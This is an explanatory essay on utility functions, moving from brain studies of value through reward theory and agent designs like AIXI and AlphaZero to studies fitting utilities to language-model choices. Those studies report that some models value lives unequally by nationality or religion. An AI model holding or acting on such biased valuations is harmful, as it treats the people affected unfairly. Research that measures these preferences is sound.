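A brain could also compare options without giving them values. In *Does the Brain Calculate Value?* (2011), Ivo Vlaev and colleagues arranged theories of choice along a spectrum. It runs from "value-first" theories, in which the brain values each option and picks the one with the highest value, to "comparison-only" theories, in which choice depends directly on comparisons and there may be no values.

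The priority heuristic, which Hayden and Niv cite, is a rule for comparing options without assigning them values. To choose between two gambles, a person first compares their worst outcomes and takes the gamble whose worst outcome is better if the difference is at least a tenth of the largest prize. Otherwise, she compares the chances of the worst outcomes and takes the gamble with the lower chance if they differ by at least 10 percentage points. If they differ by less, she takes the gamble with the larger top prize.

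This rule reproduces the choices in Allais's problem, which no utility function over money can fit. In the first choice, the worst outcomes are £1 million and nothing. They differ by more than a tenth of £5 million, so she takes the sure million. In the second choice, the worst outcome of both gambles is nothing, with chances of 90 and 89 per cent. That difference is too small to matter, so she takes the gamble with the £5 million prize.

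Other theories compare the options one feature at a time and add up the results. Suppose a crow rates fish at 8 for energy and 1 for safety, and berries at 5 and 6, and safety counts half as much as energy. If the crow values each food first, fish scores 8.5 and berries 8. If it compares them feature by feature, fish gains 3 for energy and loses 2.5 for safety, so fish again leads by 0.5. With simple addition, the two methods always lead to the same choice, so only brain recordings can distinguish them. But if the crow ignores rating differences smaller than 4, it disregards the energy difference and picks the berries.

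*Compare first, evaluate later* (Hayden, 2025) describes a recent experiment by Perkins and Rich, whose recordings indicate that the orbitofrontal cortex compares options before it evaluates them. Hayden thinks this challenges standard theories of choice, in which evaluation comes first. Even if comparison comes first, the brain still needs some measure of value, because it has to weigh a gain in energy against a loss of safety. Sripada argues that even models that compare options one feature at a time rely on a common measure of how much better one option is than another.

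### One true utility?

The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli argued in *The Futile Search for True Utility* (2013) that neuroscience is unlikely to give economists a better utility function. The utility that represents someone's choices, the pleasure she gets from the results and the activity in her brain are different things, and each can be defined and measured in several ways. A neuroscientist measuring utility has to decide which area to record from, when to record, and how to correct for the neurons' adaptation to the range of rewards on offer. These decisions can change the resulting utility, and economists would need a reason to prefer one result over another.

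Researchers disagree about whether the brain values goods or actions. In the juice experiments, most neurons respond to the juice and not to the movement needed to get it, which suggests that the monkey chooses a good first and then plans the movement. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, argues that real decisions also require values for actions. A crow choosing between fish on a distant beach and berries in the next tree has to take the flight into account. Petracca also objects that defining economic choice as choice between goods arbitrarily excludes decisions that don't fit the model.

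Fumagalli's argument is convincing against the view that a person's true utility can be read from her brain. It is less convincing against the mechanism reading, which requires only that some quantity in the brain drives choices. Several such quantities could operate at different stages of a decision, and brain stimulation can help identify which of them affect the choice. Sripada argues that value can cause choices even if it changes with context and leads to preferences that violate the axioms. This answers the objection that people are too inconsistent to have values in their brains, but it also means that finding the mechanism wouldn't give economists a utility function that fits people's choices.

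### A common scale or a common currency

Most neuroeconomists, who look for economic quantities in the brain, say that it converts all goods into a common currency. Fabian Grabenhorst and Edmund Rolls have argued that it instead represents different rewards on a common scale, much as prices in pounds let a shopper compare apples and bread while still knowing which price is for which. A value in a common currency would not identify the reward it came from, so an animal that knew only that an option was worth 7 would not know whether to peck or drink.

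The juice neurons include both kinds of signal. Neurons that encode the value of an offer respond to one particular juice, while neurons that encode the value of the chosen juice respond the same way whichever juice it is. Similarly, in the macaques that chose between bundles of two drinks, some neurons responded equally to any two bundles the monkey liked equally, and others encoded each drink separately.

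Even to compare juices on a common scale, the brain must adjust for differences in what a firing rate represents. In the stimulation example, ten extra spikes a second stand for 5 units of juice A but only 2.5 units of juice B, so a monkey that compared raw firing rates would make systematic mistakes. Yet changing the range of offers does not change monkeys' preferences. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* concludes that a later stage of the decision corrects for the adaptation.

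The evidence for a scale that covers more than drinks is broader but less direct. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe an experiment in which male macaques gave up juice to look at pictures of females, and orbitofrontal neurons followed the value of the combination. Brain scans of people show activity that rises with the value of food, money and lives saved in hypothetical moral choices. But a scan averages over thousands of neurons, so one region could respond to all these goods even if a separate group of neurons handled each one. The scans also often show this activity nearer the middle of the brain than the monkey recordings do, and nobody has fully explained why.

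A common currency doesn't have to be something the animal feels. Pober, in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, cites an experiment in which people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice. Those who were thirsty then poured themselves more of a drink after happy faces and less after angry ones, but reported no change in how they felt. Pober adds that feelings exist only in the moment, so an animal also needs a way to store what it has learned about the value of things.

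### How much choice depends on it

Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex impairs some choices but not others, which suggests that the area doesn't compute the values behind every choice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review experiments in which monkeys ate their fill of one food and then chose between foods. Healthy monkeys tend to switch to another food, but monkeys with damage to the central part of the area are much less likely to. People with damage to the area also make more circular choices between foods than healthy people do, though noisier decisions could have the same effect. The monkeys with damage still keep their basic food preferences. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals also don't need the area for simple choices between options whose value they have already experienced. They describe an alternative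 view, in which the area represents the structure of a task or environment and so helps to predict outcomes, including their value.

Results from rodents are also mixed. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to switch off part of the orbitofrontal cortex while mice chose between juices. The exchange rate between the juices changed erratically and the choices became more variable. The mice evidently needed this area when choosing, whereas Miller and colleagues conclude that in rats its value signals are used for learning instead. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) accepts the stimulation experiments as proof of a causal link, but says researchers are still working out what the orbitofrontal cortex and neighbouring areas each contribute.

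The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hayden and Niv think the brain can compute values but seldom needs to, since many choices are either obvious or too close to be worth the effort. Sripada claims that a common currency operates widely but not everywhere, and accepts that strong evidence of fixed rules or simple rankings in one kind of decision would refute his view for that kind. The monkey experiments can't settle how common such decisions are, because Stauffer's monkeys had more than 10,000 trials with each gamble, and few animals in the wild face any choice that often.

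## How does a ranking of possible futures become an agent's utility function?

An engineer can decide what a machine should value and write it into the program, whereas neuroscientists have to search for the quantity that drives a monkey's choices. In the 2015 exchange on LessWrong, the commenter defending utility functions proposed rating all possible futures, then roughly deriving a value function from the ratings. This method requires assumptions that some reasonable goals violate, and engineered systems follow it to very different degrees.

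### From a ranking to real numbers

Suppose an engineer can compare any two finite histories of a robot, and her comparisons are transitive. A utility function then exists, even though there are infinitely many histories. We can list them as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and give each history the sum of ½ᵏ over every hₖ strictly worse than it. If h is better than h′, it is also better than everything worse than h′, so its sum includes every term in the sum for h′, plus the term for h′ itself, and is therefore larger. This is the counting method we used for the crow's meals, with shrinking weights to keep the totals finite.

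The method fails when there are too many outcomes to list. Suppose an outcome is a pair of real numbers between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for speed. The robot should always prefer the safer outcome, and use speed only to break ties. Economists call this ranking lexicographic, because dictionaries order words this way. It is complete and transitive, but no utility function u fits it. If one did, each safety level s would have a gap between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1). The gaps for different levels couldn't overlap, because every outcome at a higher level beats every outcome at a lower one. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so every safety level would have a fraction to itself. But there aren't enough fractions, because they can all be put in a list and the real numbers between 0 and 1 can't.

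The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function exactly when there is a list of outcomes, possibly infinite, such that whenever x is better than y, something on the list is no better than x and no worse than y. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, claims that a utility function can express any complete and transitive preferences. This is true for finite sets, but not in general. Hibbard proposes restricting AI designs to finite sets on the grounds that they are adequate for a finite universe.

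Finite sets don't remove the difficulty once the robot faces risks. Give a fast delivery a utility of 1, a slow one 0 and an injury to a bystander −M, and suppose that no chance of injury is worth a faster delivery. If hurrying causes an injury with probability p, the robot must prefer the slow delivery, which requires

0 > (1 − p) − pM, so M > (1 − p)/p.

At a risk of one in a million, M has to exceed 999,999. No finite M is large enough for every p, so the preference violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem of Melvin Hausner, who showed that dropping continuity leads to utilities that are lists of numbers, compared in dictionary order. The paper identifies when a decision problem needs a second number, and shows that the best policies then keep many of the convenient properties they have when utility is a single number.

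A robot that ignored differences in risk smaller than one in a billion could use a single number, with M set just above a billion. It might also be more useful than a robot that always put safety first, which would almost never consider speed because nearly any two routes differ slightly in risk.

### Averaging over futures

An agent usually doesn't know which history will follow from its actions, so it has to compare expected utilities, but these may not exist. Suppose a gamble gives a utility of 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

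*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that an agent with an open enough mind can't avoid this by giving extravagant possibilities much lower probabilities. The agent gives nonzero probability to every computable environment, meaning every rule a program could follow to turn actions into observations. These probabilities must have a computable lower limit, such as 2⁻ⁱ for the ith program on a list. The agent's utility also has no upper bound, and a program can find histories with utility as high as we like.

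The proof uses B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. B(n) grows faster than any computable function, because a short program can produce a very large number. For each program that produces such a number, some environment computes the number and then delivers at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some computable function, so infinitely many of them contribute 1 or more to the expected utility. The sum is infinite or undefined for every policy, however much finite experience the agent has, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between actions.

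Most designs avoid the problem by putting a limit on utility. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, no history can total more than 10. But an agent close to the limit has little reason to care about further improvements, however large they seem to us. De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption was that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He compared such an agent to a person who cares about his perception of his family instead of his family.

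### The Bellman equation on a small tree

Even when expected utilities exist, there are too many futures for an agent to rate each one separately. Engineers usually split the utility of a history into a reward for each step and work backwards from the end. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) sets out a simple version, in which each action leads to one known state. The example below adds a lift that may break down.

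A robot has to take a parcel upstairs.

- At the start, it can take the lift, which costs 1 point, or the stairs, which cost 3. The stairs always get it upstairs. The lift does so with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets stuck.
- Upstairs, it can hand over the parcel for 10 points or leave it at the front desk for 6.
- If stuck, it can call for help and deliver late for 5 points, or wait for 2.

There are six possible histories. For example, a working lift followed by a handover totals −1 + 10 = 9. Instead of comparing whole histories, the robot can use the equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

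V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V at the next state].

V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a there, and γ is the discount on later rewards, which we can set to 1. Upstairs, the best action gives V = 10. In the stuck lift, it gives V = 5. At the start, the lift is worth

−1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 8,

and the stairs are worth −3 + 10 = 7, so the robot takes the lift. Averaging over complete histories gives the same answer, since the lift leads to a total of 9 with probability 0.8 and a total of 4 with probability 0.2.

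The saving is small here but grows quickly with the number of steps. If a robot moves among ten rooms for 20 steps and has two choices at each step, it has 2²⁰ courses of action, or about a million. It needs only 10 × 20 = 200 values, one for each room at each step. A value function can replace a rating of every future as long as the past doesn't affect which continuation is best. For example, our robot should hand over the parcel whether it lost 1 point or 3 getting upstairs.

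### A goal that no reward expresses

Some goals don't allow this. Suppose a robot passes two doors on every trip, whatever it does, and can keep left or right at each. The goal is to keep to the same side at both, so that people can predict where it will be. The policies left-left (LL) and right-right (RR) are equally good, and LR and RL are worse.

A utility function on histories handles this easily, with 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a mixed one. But suppose the reward at each step can depend only on the current state and action, which AI researchers call a Markov reward. A policy's value is then the reward at the first door plus the reward at the second, so

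V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL),

because each side contains all four rewards once. If LL and RR both have the highest possible value, then LR and RL must have it too. Rewarding left with 1 point at each door makes LL best with 2 points, but RR gets 0 and comes last. Discounting doesn't help, because the robot reaches the second door at the same time in every case.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the reverse of this example, in which the agent must take different actions in the two states. They consider three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they prove that some goals in some environments cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Some failures are trivial, since no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Others involve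 ordinary goals, such as always moving in the same direction across a grid.

They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. When they tried it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, some goals were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and more were inexpressible when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Engineers don't choose goals at random, so these results don't show how often they would run into the problem. They also show that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This may matter more in practice, because an engineer may need to know where the robot will operate before she can write its reward.

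*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when we can produce it by listing the acceptable actions in each state and letting the agent choose freely among them. In our door example, we would have to list both sides as acceptable at each door, which would also allow the mixed policies. It also follows that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would then be optimal too.

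Adding memory solves the problem of the doors. If we replace the second door with two states, "second door after keeping left" and "second door after keeping right", we can reward the matching action in each. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general way to do this. A reward machine stores just enough of the history to turn a reward that depends on the past into one that depends only on the current state, so standard learning algorithms can use it. But as with other redescriptions of outcomes, the claim that an agent maximises some reward then rules out less.

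### Settling the reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They start with preferences over gambles on finite histories. Each gamble has only finitely many possible results, so de Blanc's infinite sums don't arise.

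If the preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u, and the hypothesis is trivially true because we can define the reward for each step as the change in u. In the doors example, this gives 0 for the first choice and 1 for the second if it matches. But the reward may then depend on the whole history, which the agent might not be able to remember.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose we add the same step t to the beginning of two histories. The difference in their utilities must then change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which depends only on t. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

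u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The Bellman equation relies on this structure, but the door example violates it. If the robot kept left at the first door, left is better than right at the second, so γ(t) × (u(left) − u(right)) must be positive. If it kept right at the first door, the same difference multiplied by another value of γ(t) must be negative. Neither value of γ(t) can be negative, so no single difference meets both requirements.

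*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the theorem settles the hypothesis on its own terms, but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different sense. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that the theorem also depends on how we derive preferences over policies from preferences over histories. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better than another if its results are always better from some point onwards, which is only one way to compare policies that run forever. Abel and Ho also describe work from 2025 on goals such as keeping a total within a range. Whether another point helps then depends on the total so far, so the agent has to keep track of that total.

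A goal can satisfy all the axioms and still be hard to pursue. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the reward hypothesis hinders work on long tasks, such as the video game *The Legend of Zelda*, because nobody knows how to break a single value function for the whole game into manageable parts. This objection to using rewards for planning would hold even if rewards could express every goal.

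One reason to specify a goal rather than a policy is that goals combine better. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows the best route to a big cheese by way of a small blue one, and another by way of a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals and then plans, it can collect all three. Dewey's constructed utility functions lack this advantage, because adding two of them rewards the rat for following either route exactly but not for finding a new one.

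### Must an agent be able to compute its utility?

An agent that chooses by calculating utilities needs a utility function it can calculate. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that this is a serious restriction if the function applies to complete descriptions of the world. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the description day by day can confirm the 10 once it finds a press. If it instead reports a number close to −10 after a million days without a press, it would report the same number in a world where the agent presses the button the next day and the right answer is 10. So in a world with no press, the program must either read forever or risk being wrong.

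Demski also objects that such a function has to start from a physical description of the world. If the world consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function must include a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

His alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. They assign probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "I press the button this week", with no need for complete worlds underneath. The main requirement is that the utility of an event equals the average utility of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B can't both happen, then

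U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will never press the button, a 45 per cent chance that it will do so on the first day, 22.5 per cent on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After three days without a press, the remaining probabilities are 0.1125 for a later press and 0.1 for none, so its expected utility falls to

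10 × (0.1125 − 0.1) / 0.2125 = 0.6.

The agent can update these figures without ever evaluating an endless history. Pressing the button at once gives 10, so it should do that.

Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, but easier to believe that they have expectations about events. The juice neurons would fit this view, since they respond to the value of an offer and not to a complete future. But they would also fit ordinary utility theory, which assigns each offer a single number, its expected utility.

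One reviewer on LessWrong agreed that agents shouldn't have to define their goals in terms of physics, but thought the Jeffrey–Bolker approach only hints at a solution. It leaves open which language the events belong to and how an agent should revise its utilities as it learns. Another solution is to keep the utility function and define it over people and buttons from the start, leaving the agent to learn how physics affects them.

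The reviewer also doubted that the approach makes uncomputable goals manageable. If someone picks a program at random and presses the button when it finishes, we can calculate the probability of a press on any given day. But no algorithm can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed, because that would require knowing which programs eventually finish. Such goals can also leave an agent without a best policy. If waiting n days earned 10 − 1/n and waiting forever earned −10, waiting one more day would always be better, but never stopping would be worst. These are good reasons to avoid such goals in a design, but weaker reasons to think that people never have them, and Demski wants to allow for the possibility that people do.

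It isn't obvious whether an agent with computable preferences has a computable utility function. Richter and Wong (2000), in *Computable preference and utility*, cite a paper that gives a computable counterexample to Debreu's theorem. For gambles, Lopez-Wild (2024), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, proves that a computable utility function exists if the preferences satisfy the usual axioms and an algorithm can take any simple gamble and list the gambles that are strictly better and those that are strictly worse.

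The method resembles the one we used to find that berries had a utility of 0.7 for the crow, except that an algorithm can't always confirm that two options are equally good, because it might compare them forever without finding a difference. Instead, it looks for mixtures of fish and grain that the crow likes less than berries, and for others that it likes more. If the crow likes a mixture with a 69 per cent chance of fish less than berries, and one with a 71 per cent chance more, then the utility of berries is between 0.69 and 0.71. Further comparisons narrow the range around 0.7.

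The button goal doesn't meet the extra condition. Worlds in which the button is pressed later and later look more and more like the world in which it is never pressed, but they are all far better than that world. So although the theorem identifies a large class of preferences for which Demski's worry about computability doesn't arise, it doesn't refute him. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether every computable utility function leads to preferences of this kind, and whether the algorithm could ever be fast enough to use.

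### Three designs

Dovetail's *Ideal agent* reserves "utility maximizer" for an algorithm that maximises utility by construction, not for an agent whose choices merely satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This is close to what we have called utility as mechanism, and we can look for such a mechanism in the design of an artificial system.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent whose definition explicitly includes the expected total reward it maximises. At each step, it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for 1/1,024 as much. It then works back from the end of its lifetime, as our robot did with the parcel, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could calculate this total exactly, because there is no general way to tell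 which programs will produce an output. Hutter limits the rewards and the lifetime, so the total is finite.

AIXI receives its reward as part of its observations and adds up whatever numbers it receives, so it doesn't contain a ranking of futures in the engineer's sense. An engineer who wanted it to optimise for what happens to parcels would have to make sure that the numbers kept depending on what happens to them.

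AlphaZero, a search program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go, comes closest to following the whole recipe. It ranks futures by the game's result, scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A neural network estimates the expected result from any position, so the program doesn't need to follow each line of play to the end.

Suppose its search has tried a move three times, and the network rated the resulting positions at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The program stores the average, 0.4, as the move's value. It then explores moves with high stored values, along with promising moves it has seldom tried, and finally plays the move it explored most. If an engineer kept changing the stored 0.4 to −0.9, the search would soon turn to other moves. The stored value therefore meets the test for a mechanism, although it is an estimate of utility and the network may be wrong about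 the position. Averaging departs slightly from the Bellman equation, which uses only the best action, but the difference shrinks as the search concentrates on the best moves.

An agent can be built on a language model, which gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. An ordinary program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the text contains an instruction to search the web or run some code, the program carries it out and adds the result. This loop can run without anything rating the possible results of an action. The model does compute a score for every token, but that score determines the token's probability, and the same action can be described in many different words.

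During training, developers often give a model explicit rewards when its code passes a set of tests or a second network rates its answer highly, and adjust the model to make such answers more likely. After training, the agent can run without the tests or the second network. We can't tell from the design of the training what it leaves inside the model.

Some developers add a score that the agent uses to choose between options. For example, an agent might write eight versions of a program, run the same tests on each and submit the one that passes the most. The number of tests passed is an explicit utility, and changing how the versions are scored would change what the agent submits. A model may also write "option A: 7 out of 10" while it reasons about a task. That number is easy to find, but the model might have written it to justify a choice it was already likely to make.

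| System | Explicit score for outcomes | When the system computes it |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Expected total reward | At every choice, but only in theory |
| AlphaZero | Estimated result of the game | At every move |
| Language-model agent | None in the basic design | In training, or when a developer adds a scoring step |

Loosemore's claim in 2015 that working systems use utilities only as a small component was therefore wrong about programs like AlphaZero, but it describes many language-model agents fairly well. Companies publish few details of their most capable agents, so we can't rule out that some of these agents score outcomes more often than the basic design suggests.

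## Do language models choose as if they had utility functions?

When researchers ask large language models which of two outcomes they prefer, the answers are so consistent that a utility function predicts most of them, even though the models' basic design contains no score for outcomes. But the same function predicts what the models do in only some other situations, and in one large test it didn't predict how well they wrote.

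### From forced choices to utilities

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, because a model's answers can vary, and listed the outcomes in both orders.

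To turn the answers into utilities, they used a method based on the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. A Thurstonian model treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that fluctuates. Each time the question comes up, the utility of outcome x is a new draw from a normal distribution with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so

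P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

If the kayak has a mean utility of 1, $10 has a mean utility of 0, and both variances are 1, the probability of choosing the kayak is Φ(1/√2) ≈ Φ(0.71), or about 76 per cent. The researchers start with the observed choices and estimate the means and variances that best fit them.

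The formula makes predictions that can fail. If a horse has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, the language model should choose it over the kayak 76 per cent of the time and over the $10 92 per cent of the time. Different variances would change these percentages, but the model should still choose the outcome with the higher mean more than half the time. If a language model usually chose the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the $10 and the $10 over the horse, no means and variances would fit. The description is also compact, since 1,000 numbers have to account for the choices in all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes.

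### More consistent with size

Mazeika and colleagues found that preference cycles were rarer in larger models. In the largest, less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models.

Larger models were also more decisive, which the researchers interpret as a sign of completeness. This is a loose use of the term, because an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes has still compared them, so an indecisive agent can have complete preferences.

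The results on gambles are more informative. The Thurstonian scale comes from how consistently a model chooses one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from choices between gambles, and the two need not agree. Suppose the fitted means are −1 for $0, 0.2 for $40 and 1 for $100. If the scales do agree, an even chance of $100 or nothing has a utility of 0, and the model should choose $40 for certain slightly more often than the gamble. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of each gamble, fitted from the model's choices, with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap shrank as models grew, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. A shrinking average error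 doesn't show that the axioms hold, because it could hide systematic violations like those of the monkeys that gave distorted weights to probabilities.

The researchers also tested whether models value some situations as a means to others. They described 20 small scenarios in which two starting points led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. A value function with rewards only at the endings fitted the utilities of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, for instance if hard work made promotion less likely.

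Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values troubled them. They fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

and calculated that GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. These exchange rates are sensitive to the slope of the curve. If a is 1 for both countries, Japan's b must be 2.3 higher than America's to give a rate of ten to one. If a is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 is enough, and a difference of 2.3 gives a rate of a hundred to one. A model that pays little attention to the number of lives can therefore appear to value nationalities very unequally because of a modest difference in utility.

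Later models are just as consistent. For *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) wrote 144 teaching scenarios and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 which it preferred in each of the 10,296 possible pairs, ten times per pair. Only 0.22 per cent of the sampled sets of three scenarios formed cycles, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79 per cent of the preferences. But the scenarios were written in groups of three, in which one followed a principle of good teaching, one was neutral and one violated the principle. A model would produce much of this consistency simply by recognising good teaching.

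In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. They left out 5 per cent of the pairs in each area and predicted those answers from the rest. The predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time on average and never less than 88.9 per cent. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, says most of the preferences were sensible, such as saving more lives rather than fewer and elephants rather than cockroaches. But the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

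A model can easily achieve part of this consistency by learning which outcomes people usually call better. Most people would agree that an asteroid impact is worse than receiving $10, so such a model would rank the two the same way every time. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models grew more alike as the models became more capable, and suspected that overlapping training data was the reason. To show that a utility function is more than a summary of common opinion, we would need to compare its predictions with those of a simple rule such as "choose what most people would call better".

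### The effect of the question

A forced-choice question requires an answer even when the model has no preference. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how the models express indifference. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, averaging over both orders made the utilities fit the models' choices much better.

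This is a good reason to average, but it doesn't establish indifference. A bias towards "A" strong enough to override a weak preference would produce the same answers. We could distinguish the two by raising the amount from $3,000 a little at a time. If the model was indifferent at $3,000, it should soon choose the money in both orders, but a strong bias would keep it answering "A" over a wide range of amounts.

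In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no middle option. It favoured some countries over others, as in the earlier study. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that a model may deny valuing nationalities differently if asked outright, even though its choices as a whole imply that it does. Khan and colleagues also measured preferences differently, by averaging ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. "No preference" could be an answer that the model learned to give to sensitive questions, while the forced choice could show only how it breaks ties. A better test would offer one Japanese life, five American lives or "No preference". The model should choose the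 one Japanese life if it values that life as much as ten American lives, but the five American lives if it was only breaking ties.

Khan and colleagues also made superficial changes to opinion surveys, reversing the order of the options on the scale or asking for a number instead of the full answer. In many cases the models' answers moved by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In another experiment, five models compared versions of cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking the models to explain their ratings before giving them substantially changed some of their preferences.

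Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it were stable. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels and buried the questions in long software logs, and the rankings remained strongly correlated. The two sets of findings are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues still asked for a forced choice between two outcomes in all of these variations, whereas Khan and colleagues often changed the kind of answer the model could give. A high correlation is also easier to get across 500 outcomes that range from a kayak to an asteroid impact than among lives in 11 countries.

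People's preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments showed. Sensitivity to the question therefore doesn't show that language models lack preferences in whatever sense people have them, but it limits what we can predict from a utility function fitted to one kind of question. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may be stable in some narrower circumstances.

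### Would a model work harder for a preferred outcome?

A utility function can predict a model's choices in 94 per cent of the pairs left out of the fit and still be no guide to its other behaviour. Each outcome in those pairs also appears in many of the pairs used for fitting, and the model is asked the same question both times. Similarly, someone who has never drunk wine could learn a ranking of vineyards from reviews and answer every question about it consistently. To find out whether she cares about wine, we might test whether she would walk further for a better bottle.

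Zhou and Ackerman ran a test of this kind. They asked models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate passages from Chinese. They told each model that it was in a competition, and that if its work was judged the best, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Each model received two versions of the prompt, which differed only in whether the outcome came from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models, which were not told about the sponsor, then compared the two pieces of work.

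If the preferences acted as incentives, the work done for the preferred outcome should have won clearly more than half of the comparisons that weren't ties. It won 51.2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The table compares this with the effects of other changes to the prompt.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | 95% confidence interval |
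|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-utility outcome | Funding for care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Plea to make a great effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No sponsor or outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The third row shows that the models could do better work when asked and that the judges could recognise it, which rules out two simple explanations for the null result. The plea also changed the texts measurably, for example by making the failure reports 66 words longer on average, whereas a preferred outcome made them less than two words longer.

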